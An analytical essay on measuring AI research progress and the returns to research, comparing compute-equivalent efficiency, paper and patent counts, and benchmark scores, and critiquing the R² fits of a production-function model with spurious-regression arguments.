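A common unit would settle part of the dispute, and the best candidate is equivalent computing power. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes how to calculate it. Researchers look for a small model with some improvement that outperforms a larger model without it, preferably one of the same design. If the larger model took ten times as much computing power to train, the improvement is equivalent to at least a tenfold increase in training computing power. The method depends only on which model performs better, so the result is the same whether performance is measured by accuracy, odds or error rate.

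Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less computing power in 2019. Hardware became about 11 times more efficient over the same period, for a combined gain of about 480 times.

Similar estimates exist for other fields:

| Field | Period | Doubling time of efficiency |
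|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | 2012–2023 | 8 months |
| Computer vision, average over performance levels | 2012–2022 | 9 months |
| Image classification at AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Stockfish | 2013–2024 | 15 months |
| Solvers for logic problems | 1997–2018 | About 2 years |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years |

Software fields progress at different speeds, even when measured in a common unit. The estimates for machine learning are fairly close together, but the two for vision differ almost as much as any other pair, which suggests that the method of measurement matters as much as the field. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) finds that the pace reported by Hernandez and Brown could vary by around a factor of ten depending on the target accuracy researchers choose. An easy target makes better algorithms look less important, because early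 models could reach it just by using more computing power.

The proportion of computing power that an improvement saves also depends on scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) distinguishes improvements that work at any scale from those that help little, or even hurt performance, until models become large. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function, f(C), where a new method needs computing power C/f(C) to match an old method that uses C. A fair comparison between two fields would have to specify both the scale and the level of performance.

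Converting a benchmark gain into an equivalent increase in training compute can give a very uncertain result. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is equivalent to about 500 times more training compute at the paper's central exchange rate. With the rates from individual generations of Llama models, the figure ranges from about 130 to 40,000 times.

A year's papers or patents can't be converted into an equivalent amount of extra computing power. Researchers could add up the computing power saved by the methods that papers describe, but that would leave out contributions that save none, such as proofs.

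## Whether a measure records new knowledge or the effort put in

Economists disagree about what some of these series measure. Douglas and Verstyuk count papers as output, the Y in their production function. Other economists use paper counts to measure effort, because a paper is evidence that somebody did research, whether or not they learned much from it.

### Papers as output and papers as input

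The clearest example of papers as an input is Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 dissertation on machine learning. Besiroglu measured output by performance on 93 benchmarks, and the research behind it by publication data. Besiroglu found that research productivity, the progress that a given amount of research yields, fell by 4 to 26 per cent a year, depending on the subfield and the statistical model.

As with computer chips, part of any such decline may come from measuring progress in percentages. In an example from an essay published by the OECD, crop yields rise by the same amount every year, but their growth rate slows from 1.5 to 1 per cent.

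Whether papers are treated as input or output has a larger effect, because it reverses the meaning of a rising paper count. Suppose the number of papers in a field doubles over ten years while its benchmarks improve at the same pace as before. The field's output has doubled by Douglas and Verstyuk's method, but its productivity has halved by Besiroglu's, because it needs twice as much effort to make the same progress.

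An error in the number of papers also biases measured productivity growth in opposite directions, depending on how papers are used. If language models make writing easier and add 5 percentage points to the annual growth of papers without any extra discoveries, productivity growth will look 5 points too high when papers are the output and 5 points too low when they are the input.

Papers can't measure both new knowledge and the effort put in within the same equation, because the returns to research, r, would then be the growth rate of papers divided by itself, which is 1 in every field and period. An economist could instead use two equations, one in which researchers and computers produce papers and another in which the papers lead to better programs. But then Douglas and Verstyuk's close fit for papers would describe only the first equation, and wouldn't show how much the papers improved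 the programs.

Economists have also used patents to measure both new knowledge and effort, and Erdil and colleagues point out that changes in patent law can make either measure misleading. If a new law doubles the number of patents, an economist who treats patents as effort will see effort appear to double with no effect on technology, and may wrongly conclude that effort hardly matters.

Erdil and colleagues propose that adding a measure of effort to a model should, at a minimum, significantly improve its predictions of progress. The number of tests run on Stockfish meets this standard. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of the number of American researchers does not meet it when used to explain productivity in the whole economy (p = 0.13).

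That failure doesn't prove that researchers are useless, because their number and the level of productivity both rose so steadily that the correlation between them is 0.974. This makes it hard to tell the effect of more researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. The 67 years of data are equivalent to only 67 × (1 − 0.974²), or about 3, independent observations for separating the two effects. Machine learning has even less data of this kind. Erdil and colleagues had a single average growth rate of efficiency for most of the software fields they studied, which is too little to run the test.

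### Computing power as part of the score

A laboratory can raise a benchmark score without any new idea by using more computing power, though not by writing more papers. If it retrains last year's program with ten times as much computing power, and the scaling exponent is a typical 0.1, performance improves by about 26 per cent. That may set a record although nobody there has discovered anything. On ImageNet, differences in computing power explain 71 per cent of the variance in performance between models, according to earlier research that Besiroglu and colleagues cite.

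When Douglas and Verstyuk apply their equation to benchmark records, computing power is therefore on both sides. On the right, K is a resource that helps researchers make discoveries. On the left, part of the score simply reflects the size of the computer:

growth of score = (scaling exponent × growth of training compute) + gain from better methods

Benchmark scores would rise with computing power even if computers contributed nothing to discovery. A benchmark series that follows computing power is therefore weak evidence that computing power helps to produce knowledge, and the same is true of chess ratings.

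The usual remedy is to measure algorithmic efficiency instead, which doubles when a method reaches the same capability with half the computing power. Training an old program on a larger machine leaves it unchanged. This is only a partial remedy, since measured efficiency can rise just because developers train bigger models, as the experiments with transformers and LSTMs showed.

### Computing power as a separate input

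Another option is to keep the benchmark score as the output and include each model's computing power among the inputs. Besiroglu and colleagues did this for two computer vision tasks in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*. They used 96 models that classify ImageNet photographs and 40 that locate objects in MS COCO photographs, all from 2012 to 2021.

They measured each model's contribution by comparing it with the models that researchers of the time used as a baseline:

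gain = ln(new accuracy / old accuracy) + ln(old error rate / new error rate)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 84 per cent, the gain is 0.27, which is the rise in the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The increase in accuracy contributes 0.05 and the fall in the error rate from 20 to 16 per cent contributes 0.22, so improvements still count when accuracy is close to 100 per cent.

For labour, they estimated the ability of each research team instead of counting its members. They trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning publications to predict a paper's citations and the standing of its journal from the authors' track records. The network had to compress those records into one number, which they used as the measure of human capital. Publication data are again an input, but they are used to estimate how good the researchers are rather than how much research they did.

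Besiroglu and colleagues then compared teams that published in the same year and so could draw on the same published knowledge. They estimated each elasticity with and without an additional time trend:

| Task | Elasticity of computing power | Elasticity of human capital | Implied share of spending on computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.11–0.14 | 0.25–0.35 | 29–31% |
| Object detection | 0.25 | 0.32–0.35 | 41–44% |
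| Both together | 0.15–0.18 | 0.28–0.30 | 34–37% |

The last column is the elasticity of computing power divided by the sum of the two elasticities. In a competitive market, a firm should spend this share of its research budget on computing. Even the lowest figure is well above the 0.20 that Douglas and Verstyuk took from the research industry's accounts and considered an upper bound. If computing power grows by 35 per cent a year and labour by 3 per cent, their equation gives a doubling time of 7.4 years at an α of 0.20, 5.6 years at 0.29 and about 4 years at 0.44. The higher values would bring the predictions closer to the benchmark measures and further from papers and patents.

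However, this study measures the computing power that each team used to train the model it tested. A team that trained a larger version of a known design could beat the baseline, and the gain would enter the regression as a new idea produced with a lot of capital. Besiroglu and colleagues show that their formula implies a power law between computing power and error, which is what scaling laws describe. Their elasticity therefore combines two effects of computing power, which helps researchers discover better methods and also raises the score directly.

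### Returns to research in four fields

Erdil and colleagues avoided this problem in four fields of software by using efficiency to measure output. To measure effort, they counted how many people in the OpenAlex catalogue had written papers on each subject.

| Field | Doubling time of efficiency | Estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
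| Solvers for logic problems | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

In reinforcement learning, efficiency refers to how much practice a program needs, not how much computing power.

All four central estimates of r exceed 1, the level above which progress would speed up if AI systems did all the research. Suppose an improvement doubles the number of AI researchers that a laboratory can run on the same computers. If r is 1.44, doubling the workforce eventually makes the software 2.7 times as efficient, so the laboratory can run 2.7 times as many researchers and the next round of growth is larger. If r is 0.8, efficiency rises only 1.7-fold, and each round is smaller than the one before.

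Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else held research back, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

Three of the four intervals include values below 1, so the data don't rule out a slowdown in those fields. The interval for logic solvers doesn't, but the output figure for that field is especially rough. Erdil and colleagues estimated it by combining the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware with a paper's finding, taken from its summary, that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

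The estimates also depend heavily on who counts as a researcher. Erdil and colleagues also report the simple ratios of the two growth rates, which imply that the number of authors grew by about 89 per cent a year in computer vision but only 9 per cent for logic solvers. This is why vision has the lower r even though its efficiency grew much faster.

The number of vision authors grew so quickly partly because it counts only people who wrote papers on both computer vision and deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. That combination was still new in 2012. If Erdil and colleagues had assumed that effort grew as fast as the number of all AI papers, about 7 per cent a year, the simple ratio for vision would have been 13 instead of 1.45. Neither measure is clearly right, because the narrow one leaves out earlier and neighbouring research that vision specialists relied on, and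 the broad one consists mostly of papers unrelated to vision.

### The cost of training and the cost of running a model

Two papers from autumn 2026 use different kinds of efficiency as the output. Cunningham and colleagues use training efficiency, because a laboratory that trains more efficiently gets a more capable model from the same computing power, and a more capable model is more useful in research. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* for inference efficiency, the amount of useful work a trained model does per unit of computing power. A laboratory with a fixed stock of computers can run more automated researchers only if each one needs less computing power.

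Tadepalli measures capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, separately from efficiency and calculates returns for both. Progress accelerates only if both returns are above 1. If models need less computing power but can't take on new tasks, the work that only people can do limits progress. If models take on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the laboratory has to spread the same computing power over more work.

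The central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as the probability of an acceleration.

The 1.07 is the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, divided by the growth rate of staff at leading laboratories, 0.86 a year. (Both are continuous rates, so 0.69 would mean doubling every year.) The only direct estimate of inference efficiency comes from the prices of a small group of freely available models over about a year and a half. Tadepalli therefore gave it only half the weight and divided the rest equally among three estimates based on training efficiency, which by Tadepalli's own argument is the wrong kind to use.

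Other reasonable choices give very different results. The table shows several growth rates of efficiency divided by two measures of effort: staff alone, and staff combined with the computing power used for experiments. The combined measure grows at 1.15 a year, because Tadepalli gives computing power a weight of about two thirds, based on its share of research spending.

| Measure of efficiency | Growth rate per year | Returns, staff only | Returns, staff and experiments |
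|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, estimated from prices | 1.17 | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| Training on text | 0.99 | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| Training, excluding gains that depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Tadepalli's weighted average | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| All software improvements, highest estimate | 2.30 | 2.68 | 2.00 |

Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, the highest of which is a tenfold gain each year. With the weighted average, adding experiments to the measure of effort moves the result from just above 1 to clearly below 1.

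Inference efficiency can also rise without a discovery. Developers can train a small model for much longer than usual so that it performs as well as a larger one and costs less to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting the computing power needed to run a model by 90% requires 10 to 100 times as much computing power for training. A laboratory that makes this trade becomes ten times as efficient at inference, although it may have used only well-known methods. Economists could avoid counting the trade as progress by measuring the combined cost of training a model and running it for a fixed amount of work.

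Cunningham and colleagues are somewhat more cautious than Tadepalli. They calculate that a self-sustaining acceleration requires each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They estimate that the actual effect has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, but that it has been growing.

### Evidence from what laboratories buy

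Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, avoid measuring output altogether. They assume that an AI company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and computing power for the research it wants to do. The way the mix changes when prices change then shows how easily one can replace the other:

ln(research compute per employee) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

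The coefficient σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing and the company responds by using 2 per cent more computing power per employee, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, a growing number of AI researchers could keep making progress with a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. When it is below 1, they would eventually have too little computing power for their experiments. Research could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as technology advanced, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

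They had 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, from 2014 to 2024. Their basic equation gave a σ of 2.58, which suggests that staff and computing power are good substitutes. They also tried a version in which researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest models, so each experiment takes more computing power as models grow. That version gave a σ of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means that extra staff are of no use without extra experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues had found values close to 1 for computer vision.

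The weakest part of the data is research compute, which companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the version with large experiments, they also added training compute as an explanatory variable, so that regression partly explains training compute with itself.

The one-third figure is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. That makes the ratio of research to training nine to one instead of one to three, although the two sources may define these categories differently. An error of the same factor every year would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over the decade could distort it badly.

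Even with perfect data, this method could show whether people and computers can replace each other in research, but not how much knowledge the research produced or how quickly ideas are getting harder to find. To judge whether progress would accelerate, Whitfill and Wu still need an estimate of the returns to research, which requires a measure of output.

### What laboratories could publish

Most of the missing figures are in the laboratories' own records. The most useful would be these:

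- The computing power used to train each major model since 2024, which outsiders can now estimate only roughly. Cunningham and colleagues want this in order to measure training efficiency.
- The computing power that successive models need to complete the same set of tasks equally well. This would replace estimates of inference efficiency based on prices.
- Research spending, divided between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report this split. According to Cunningham and colleagues, no public data exist on the last item.
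- The number of researchers and engineers, separate from sales and administrative staff.

Tadepalli estimates that knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether progress will accelerate, while knowing all the other inputs exactly would remove 24 per cent. Some laboratories have begun to publish related information. Anthropic divided its research and development work into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI had automated each one, but it released only the overall shares, which are too general to estimate a model like Tadepalli's.

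These records would let economists measure effort directly instead of using papers or authors as a substitute. To separate the effects of better methods from those of bigger computers, laboratories would also have to retrain some older designs at today's scale, which is expensive. Even complete records would not show how much of the progress extra resources caused, because laboratories give more staff and computing power to projects that already look promising. A laboratory could find out by randomly assigning computing budgets to comparable research teams and comparing their efficiency gains.

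## What a higher R² does and does not show

Douglas and Verstyuk's equation fitted patents best of the six measures, with an R² of 0.93, and image classification worst, with 0.66. These figures don't show that patents are the most reliable measure of progress or that image classification is the least, because R² also depends on how many years a series covers, how fast it grows and what scale it is on, and the six measures differ in all of these.

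### The case for taking the fits seriously

A researcher who can adjust several numbers in an equation can make it fit almost any rising series. Douglas and Verstyuk adjusted only the height of the curve. They took its steepness from sources with no data on papers, patents or benchmarks, so the curve could easily have been far too steep or too flat.

Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that the equation fits reasonably well over five decades, and they find its simplicity remarkable. This is a fair argument for the equation as a rough description of papers and patents, but a weaker one for the other four measures, which have only 9 to 22 observations each. It gives no reason to prefer one measure to another.

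Many statisticians would give the R² values themselves little weight. Kellermann's *Fun with R2* quotes a warning against treating a high R² as evidence for a model or a low one as evidence against it, because the standard regression model does not require R² to be high.

### Longer series get higher values

Carnegie Mellon's *F-Tests, R2, and Other Distractions* (2015), a set of lecture notes, gives a formula for the R² of a straight-line relation that is correct in every respect. For a series that grows steadily on a logarithmic scale, it becomes

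R² = b²V / (b²V + s²)

Here b is the growth rate, V is the variance of the years in the sample, and s is the standard error, the typical distance of a point from the trend. V grows roughly with the square of the number of years. A longer series therefore has a higher R² even if its points lie no closer to the trend.

Suppose a series doubles every ten years, or grows 6.9 per cent a year, and its standard error is 0.3, so that a typical point is about a third above the trend or a quarter below it. The table shows the expected R² and the growth rate's margin of error for samples of different lengths.

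| Sample | R² | 95% margin for the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 yearly points | 0.26 | ± 9.2 percentage points |
| 14 yearly points | 0.46 | ± 4.3 points |
| 26 yearly points | 0.75 | ± 1.6 points |
| 26 points: 1970, 1980, 1990, then yearly from 2000 to 2022 | 0.89 | ± 1.0 point |

The relation is the same in every row, but the short series has a low R² because nine years contain little growth for the equation to predict. The margin of error is more informative because it shows that nine points can't establish whether the series is growing.

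The last row has the spacing that Douglas and Verstyuk describe, and its 26 points match their count for papers. Without the three points before 2000, R² falls from 0.89 to 0.70. The fit "over five decades" depends heavily on those three points because they lie far from the middle of the sample, and an error in one of them would affect it far more than an error in a recent year.

The six reported R² values follow almost the same order as the lengths of the series. The three longest series have the three highest values, and the two shortest have the two lowest. Swapping papers with patents and image classification with language modelling would make the orders match exactly. With only six measures, this could be partly chance, but it is also what one would expect if the equation described all of them equally well.

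Fast growth raises R² too. If the nine-point series doubled every three years instead of every ten, with the same scatter around its trend, its R² would be 0.80. The benchmark measures double about every three years, which partly offsets the lowering of R² by their short histories.

### A wrong slope can still score well

The formula above assumes the slope is right. Douglas and Verstyuk fixed the slope in advance, so the equation can predict the wrong growth rate and still have a high R².

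Suppose a series grows at a steady rate b with no noise at all, and the equation predicts growth of m. Because the height of the curve is free, it crosses the data in the middle of the period. At t years from the middle, the equation's error is (b − m)t, while the series is bt away from its mean. R² is one minus the ratio of the squares:

R² = 1 − (1 − m/b)²

An equation that predicts half the actual growth has an R² of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, and so does one that predicts one and a half times the actual growth. An equation that predicts twice the actual growth has an R² of zero, the same as a flat line.

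The table shows the formula's results for a count of papers that doubles every ten years and a benchmark measure that doubles every 2.75 years, the middle of the reported range. The calculations use the same assumed growth rates as before, 35 per cent a year for computing power and 3 per cent for labour.

| Prediction | Predicted growth | R² for papers | R² for a benchmark measure |
|---|---|---|---|
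| Douglas and Verstyuk's equation, α = 0.20 | 9.4% a year | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| The same equation, α = 0.45 (the economy-wide value) | 17.4% a year | −1.3 | 0.90 |
| Doubling every two years | 34.7% a year | −15 | 0.86 |

For papers, the test clearly separates these predictions. An α of 0.20 does well, even though the growth it predicts is more than a third too fast, while the alternatives fail badly.

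Douglas and Verstyuk write that their predictions fit much better than a doubling every two years. That is true of papers, but the reverse is true of the benchmark measure, which doubles every 2.75 years. This is closer to two years than to the 7.4 years their equation predicts. The equation has an R² of 0.61 on this measure even though its prediction misses almost two thirds of the growth.

The formula can also convert R² into the share of actual growth that the equation predicted, if a wrong slope is the only source of error. On that assumption, the reported R² values for the four measures other than papers and patents give shares between 42 per cent (image classification) and 54 per cent (chess). Noise in the data also lowers R², so the true shares may be somewhat higher. The rounded growth rates in the table give a lower share, 37 per cent, probably because the price of computing fell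 faster than those rates imply.

### Several definitions of R²

These calculations assume that R² is one minus the error ratio. Other definitions exist, and Carnegie Mellon's notes show that they agree when a researcher fits a straight line by least squares, choosing both its height and its slope to make the squared errors as small as possible. They need not agree when the slope is fixed. For a noiseless series and an equation that predicts half its growth, four common definitions give four different answers:

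| Definition | R² |
|---|---|
| Variance of the predictions divided by variance of the data | 0.25 |
| Covariance of predictions and data divided by variance of the data | 0.50 |
| One minus the ratio of squared errors to squared deviations | 0.75 |
| Squared correlation between predictions and data | 1.00 |

The squared correlation ignores slope, because any two rising straight lines are perfectly correlated, however different their slopes. Douglas and Verstyuk don't say which definition of R² they used. If they used the squared correlation, their R² values don't test the predicted growth rate, and they don't support the estimate that the equation captured about half the growth of the benchmark measures.

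R² has more definitions than these four. According to *Pitfalls of R2*, Tarald Kvålseth listed eight in 1985. Some can be negative. Estima, a maker of statistical software, reports R² only for methods that minimise squared errors, because others can give negative values even when the equation has an intercept.

### Different scales give different values

Even with one agreed definition, Carnegie Mellon's notes advise against comparing R² between data sets or between different transformations of the same data. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where R² is 1. A straight line fitted to the same numbers without the transformation has an R² of 0.87.

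With a fixed slope, the choice of scale matters even more, because it changes the growth rate the equation has to match. In the ImageNet competition, accuracy rose from about 72 to 98 per cent between 2010 and 2017. If progress was smooth, accuracy grew by 4.4 per cent a year in log terms, and an equation that predicts 9.4 per cent has an R² of −0.29. If progress is measured by the inverse of the error rate instead, growth was 38 per cent a year and the same equation has an R² of 0.44. The reported 0.66 for image classification depends on a conversion that Douglas and Verstyuk don't specify, and a different one could have moved that measure well up or down the ranking.

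A high R² also doesn't show that a model has the right form. The notes describe 200 simulated points scattered around a curve that falls and then rises. A straight line fitted to them had an R² of 0.745, even though it is plainly the wrong model. Swapping the two variables in an ordinary regression leaves R² unchanged, so a high value can't show whether computing power produced progress or promising results led companies to buy more computers.

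### Why rising series fit each other

Series that rise over time tend to correlate whether or not they are connected. A savings account that pays 7 per cent interest a year doubles about every ten years. Its balance would therefore predict the number of AI papers almost perfectly, with only the size of the first deposit adjusted to fit.

The problem also affects series without a steady trend. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. Each series had 50 values. They ran the standard test for a relationship on each pair. The test should give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, but it gave one for 76 of the 100 pairs.

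When five unrelated random walks were used to predict a sixth, the false alarm rate rose to 96 per cent and the average R² was 0.59. Longer series don't help, because false alarms become more common as random walks get longer.

Random walks cause this because a series that is high one year is usually still high the next, so 50 values contain far less information than 50 independent values would. Two such series will look related if they drift in the same direction, or in opposite directions, for a while. When Granger and Newbold used the yearly changes instead of the levels, the false alarm rate for pairs fell to 8 per cent and the average R² to 0.004.

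They also gave an example with real data. David Sheppard had used money supply and certain kinds of spending to predict British consumption from 1947 to 1962. R², adjusted for the number of variables, was 0.99 for levels and −0.03 for yearly changes.

A straight line fitted against time can also have a misleadingly high R². *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* reports that a line fitted to a random walk with no trend has an R² of around 0.44, whatever the length of the series. *Spurious regression*, a set of course notes, warns that R² can be artificially high whenever the predicted variable has a trend, as all six measures of AI progress do.

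Granger and Newbold recommend checking the errors with the Durbin-Watson statistic, which compares each error with the one before it. The statistic is close to 2 if the errors are independent and close to 0 if each resembles the last. In their view, a low value means the equation has the wrong form, however high its R². The lowest value they had come across was 0.093, in an equation with an R² of 0.99.

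Douglas and Verstyuk don't report this statistic, but the errors of their equation run mostly in one direction in the early years and in the other direction later. With 22 yearly observations, as they have for chess, the statistic would be about 0.02 if a wrong slope were the only source of error. Random scatter would raise it.

The best defence against the charge of spurious fit is that economic theory determined the equation in advance. A referee put a similar argument to Granger and Newbold, who agreed it had some merit but replied that economic theories are usually vague about delays between cause and effect and give no information about how the errors should behave. They also pointed out that a theory that holds for levels should hold for changes too, so its supporters lose nothing by testing both.

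### Two kinds of measurement error

A low R² can also come from a measure that tracks knowledge correctly but imprecisely. In the example with 26 yearly points, R² is 0.75 and the standard error is 0.3. If random miscounting of papers doubled the standard error to 0.6, R² would fall to 0.43. On average, the paper count would still grow at the right rate, and a researcher with enough data could recover that rate.

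Errors that rise with the inputs raise R² instead. Suppose that knowledge grows by 6 per cent a year and the equation predicts 9.4 per cent. An accurate measure of knowledge would have an R² of 0.68. Suppose also that universities expect every researcher to publish a certain number of papers, whether or not they have made a discovery. As universities hire more researchers and give them more computers, the number of papers grows by 9.4 per cent a year. Using the paper count as the measure raises R² to 1, although it overstates the growth of knowledge by more than half.

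Benchmark scores can have the same kind of error, since a larger computer raises a score directly as well as helping researchers make discoveries. The measure with the highest R² may therefore be the one that follows resources most closely, even though the purpose was to measure what those resources produced.

Researchers can't distinguish errors in the measure from errors in the equation using R² alone. An R² of 0.66 for image classification could mean that the measure is noisy, that the equation is wrong, or that the measure picks up something the inputs don't explain, such as an unusually good idea. To find out which, researchers need a second measure of the same progress whose errors have different causes. Trajtenberg, for example, compared patents on scanners with estimates of the scanners' medical benefit.

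### A warning from American productivity data

A close fit can prove little. In Bloom and colleagues' data on the American economy, the figures for researchers and productivity have a correlation of 0.974, so a regression of one on the other would have an R² of 0.95, higher than any of the six fits for AI.

Erdil and colleagues tried to use the same figures to estimate the two exponents in the Jones equation, λ (the effect of research effort) and β (the rate at which ideas get harder to find). They allowed for random variation in productivity. A simple regression could not handle this variation because American productivity sometimes fell, as it did between 1976 and 1983. Histories simulated from the fitted model look much like the real one.

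The fitted model nevertheless provides little evidence that research effort matters. The estimate of λ is 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and the estimate of β is 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. A model in which the number of researchers has no effect fits almost as well (p = 0.13). When Erdil and colleagues refitted their model to 100 resampled versions of the data, λ was negative in six of them, which would mean that more research slowed progress.

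The close correlation leaves the equivalent of only about 3 of the 67 years for estimating λ and β separately, but the ratio of the exponents, r, is much better determined than either one. Among the resampled versions with a positive λ, the median r was 0.251, with a standard error of 0.056. Restricting the sample this way assumes that research effort has an effect, which the data fail to establish. Without that assumption, the standard error was 17.4, and Erdil and colleagues explain that it should be infinite because λ and β can both be close to zero.

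Machine learning has fewer years of data than the American economy. If computing power and labour in AI research were as closely correlated as these two series, 26 observations would contain little more than one observation's worth of information about their separate effects. Douglas and Verstyuk avoided this problem by taking α from the research industry's accounts, so their fits can't confirm that the division between computing power and labour is right. Stockfish's testing volume and efficiency moved less closely together, which is one reason Erdil and colleagues could detect an effect of effort there.

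### Guzey's criticism and the reply

Guzey, Rischel and three colleagues had earlier objected, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), to Bloom and colleagues' use of total factor productivity as a measure of innovation. US total factor productivity fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982, while transistors per chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields rose by 16 per cent. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, which would mean that Italian technology had got worse over that period if the measure were accurate.

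Guzey and colleagues also argue that the result for computer chips depends on who counts as a researcher. Bloom and colleagues' main estimate is that research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, but their narrower count, which excludes research unrelated to semiconductors, gives an eightfold rise. Guzey and colleagues show that three further adjustments, for other uses of semiconductors, less talented researchers and more bureaucratic companies, could turn the rise into a fall. The sizes of these adjustments are guesses, and even Guzey and colleagues find it implausible that effort stayed constant.

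Bloom and his co-authors replied in September 2021 that nothing in the essay argued forcefully against their main point that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They wrote that rejecting this point for computer chips would require believing that as many researchers of constant quality worked on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. They added that their case would be stronger if productivity grew in a straight line while research grew exponentially.

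The reply is convincing about chips, where few people would dispute that effort rose greatly. It doesn't address the objection that productivity fell during years of obvious technical progress. It also came before Erdil and colleagues' analysis, which they believe strengthens the criticism of the input measure. A close link between the number of researchers and productivity would have been some evidence that Bloom and colleagues had chosen the right input, but the statistical test did not show one.

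### Better tests

The six fits would be more informative if they all covered the same years. The language-modelling series runs only from 2014 to 2021, so all six would have to use that period. This would remove the advantage of the long series, although differences in growth rate and scale would remain. Within one measure, researchers can compare competing equations by their average squared error, which Carnegie Mellon's notes recommend over R².

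Researchers could also let the data choose the slope:

ln Y = a + s × (α ln K + (1 − α) ln L)

The purpose of estimating s is to see how far it is from 1, its value if the equation is right, not to improve the fit. With the growth rates used above, s would be about 0.74 for papers and 2.7 for a benchmark measure that doubles every 2.75 years. So the equation is too steep for papers and far too flat for benchmarks, which an R² of 0.87 or 0.61 does not show.

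Following Granger and Newbold's advice to fit changes as well as levels would mean testing whether papers or patents grow faster in years when computing power and labour do. Douglas and Verstyuk report that labour grew more slowly after 2000 and that their series for computing power is consistent with a recent slowdown in Moore's law. But patents and the benchmark measures grew faster in recent years, the opposite of what the equation predicts. They suggest that a rising share of computing power going to AI could explain the difference, in which case the test needs better data on that share.

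Yearly changes are also noisy. If each yearly figure has an independent error of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, the change from one year to the next has an error of about 0.42, more than four times the predicted growth of 0.094. The price of computing power is also partly interpolated, so some of the yearly changes in K are artificial. Failing to find a link in yearly changes would therefore be weak evidence that there is none. Averages over five years or more would be more useful.

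Another improvement is to compare the equation with a plain time trend instead of with the mean:

R² against the trend = 1 − (equation's squared errors / trend's squared errors)

A positive R² against the trend means that the inputs predict the series better than the date does. In the example with 26 yearly points, an equation that predicts growth of 9.4 per cent for a series that grows by 6.9 per cent has an ordinary R² of 0.65, but an R² of −0.38 against the trend. The comparison slightly favours the trend because it has two adjustable numbers and the equation has one.

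Testing the models on years not used in the fitting removes that advantage. Researchers could fit both models to the data up to, say, 2012 and compare their predictions for the following decade. They should hold back a block of later years because a single missing year is easy to guess from its neighbours. If the equation matched both series in 2012 and the growth rates stayed the same, its predictions for 2022 would be about 28 per cent too high for papers and too low by a factor of nearly five for the benchmark measure.

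The years since 2022 would be an even fairer test, because Douglas and Verstyuk's labour series ends that year and they have already published their value of α. Patents are the easiest series to extend, although complete figures stop at 2024 and China has been ending its patent subsidies. A wrong prediction for papers would be hard to interpret, because language models have made papers easier to write since 2022.
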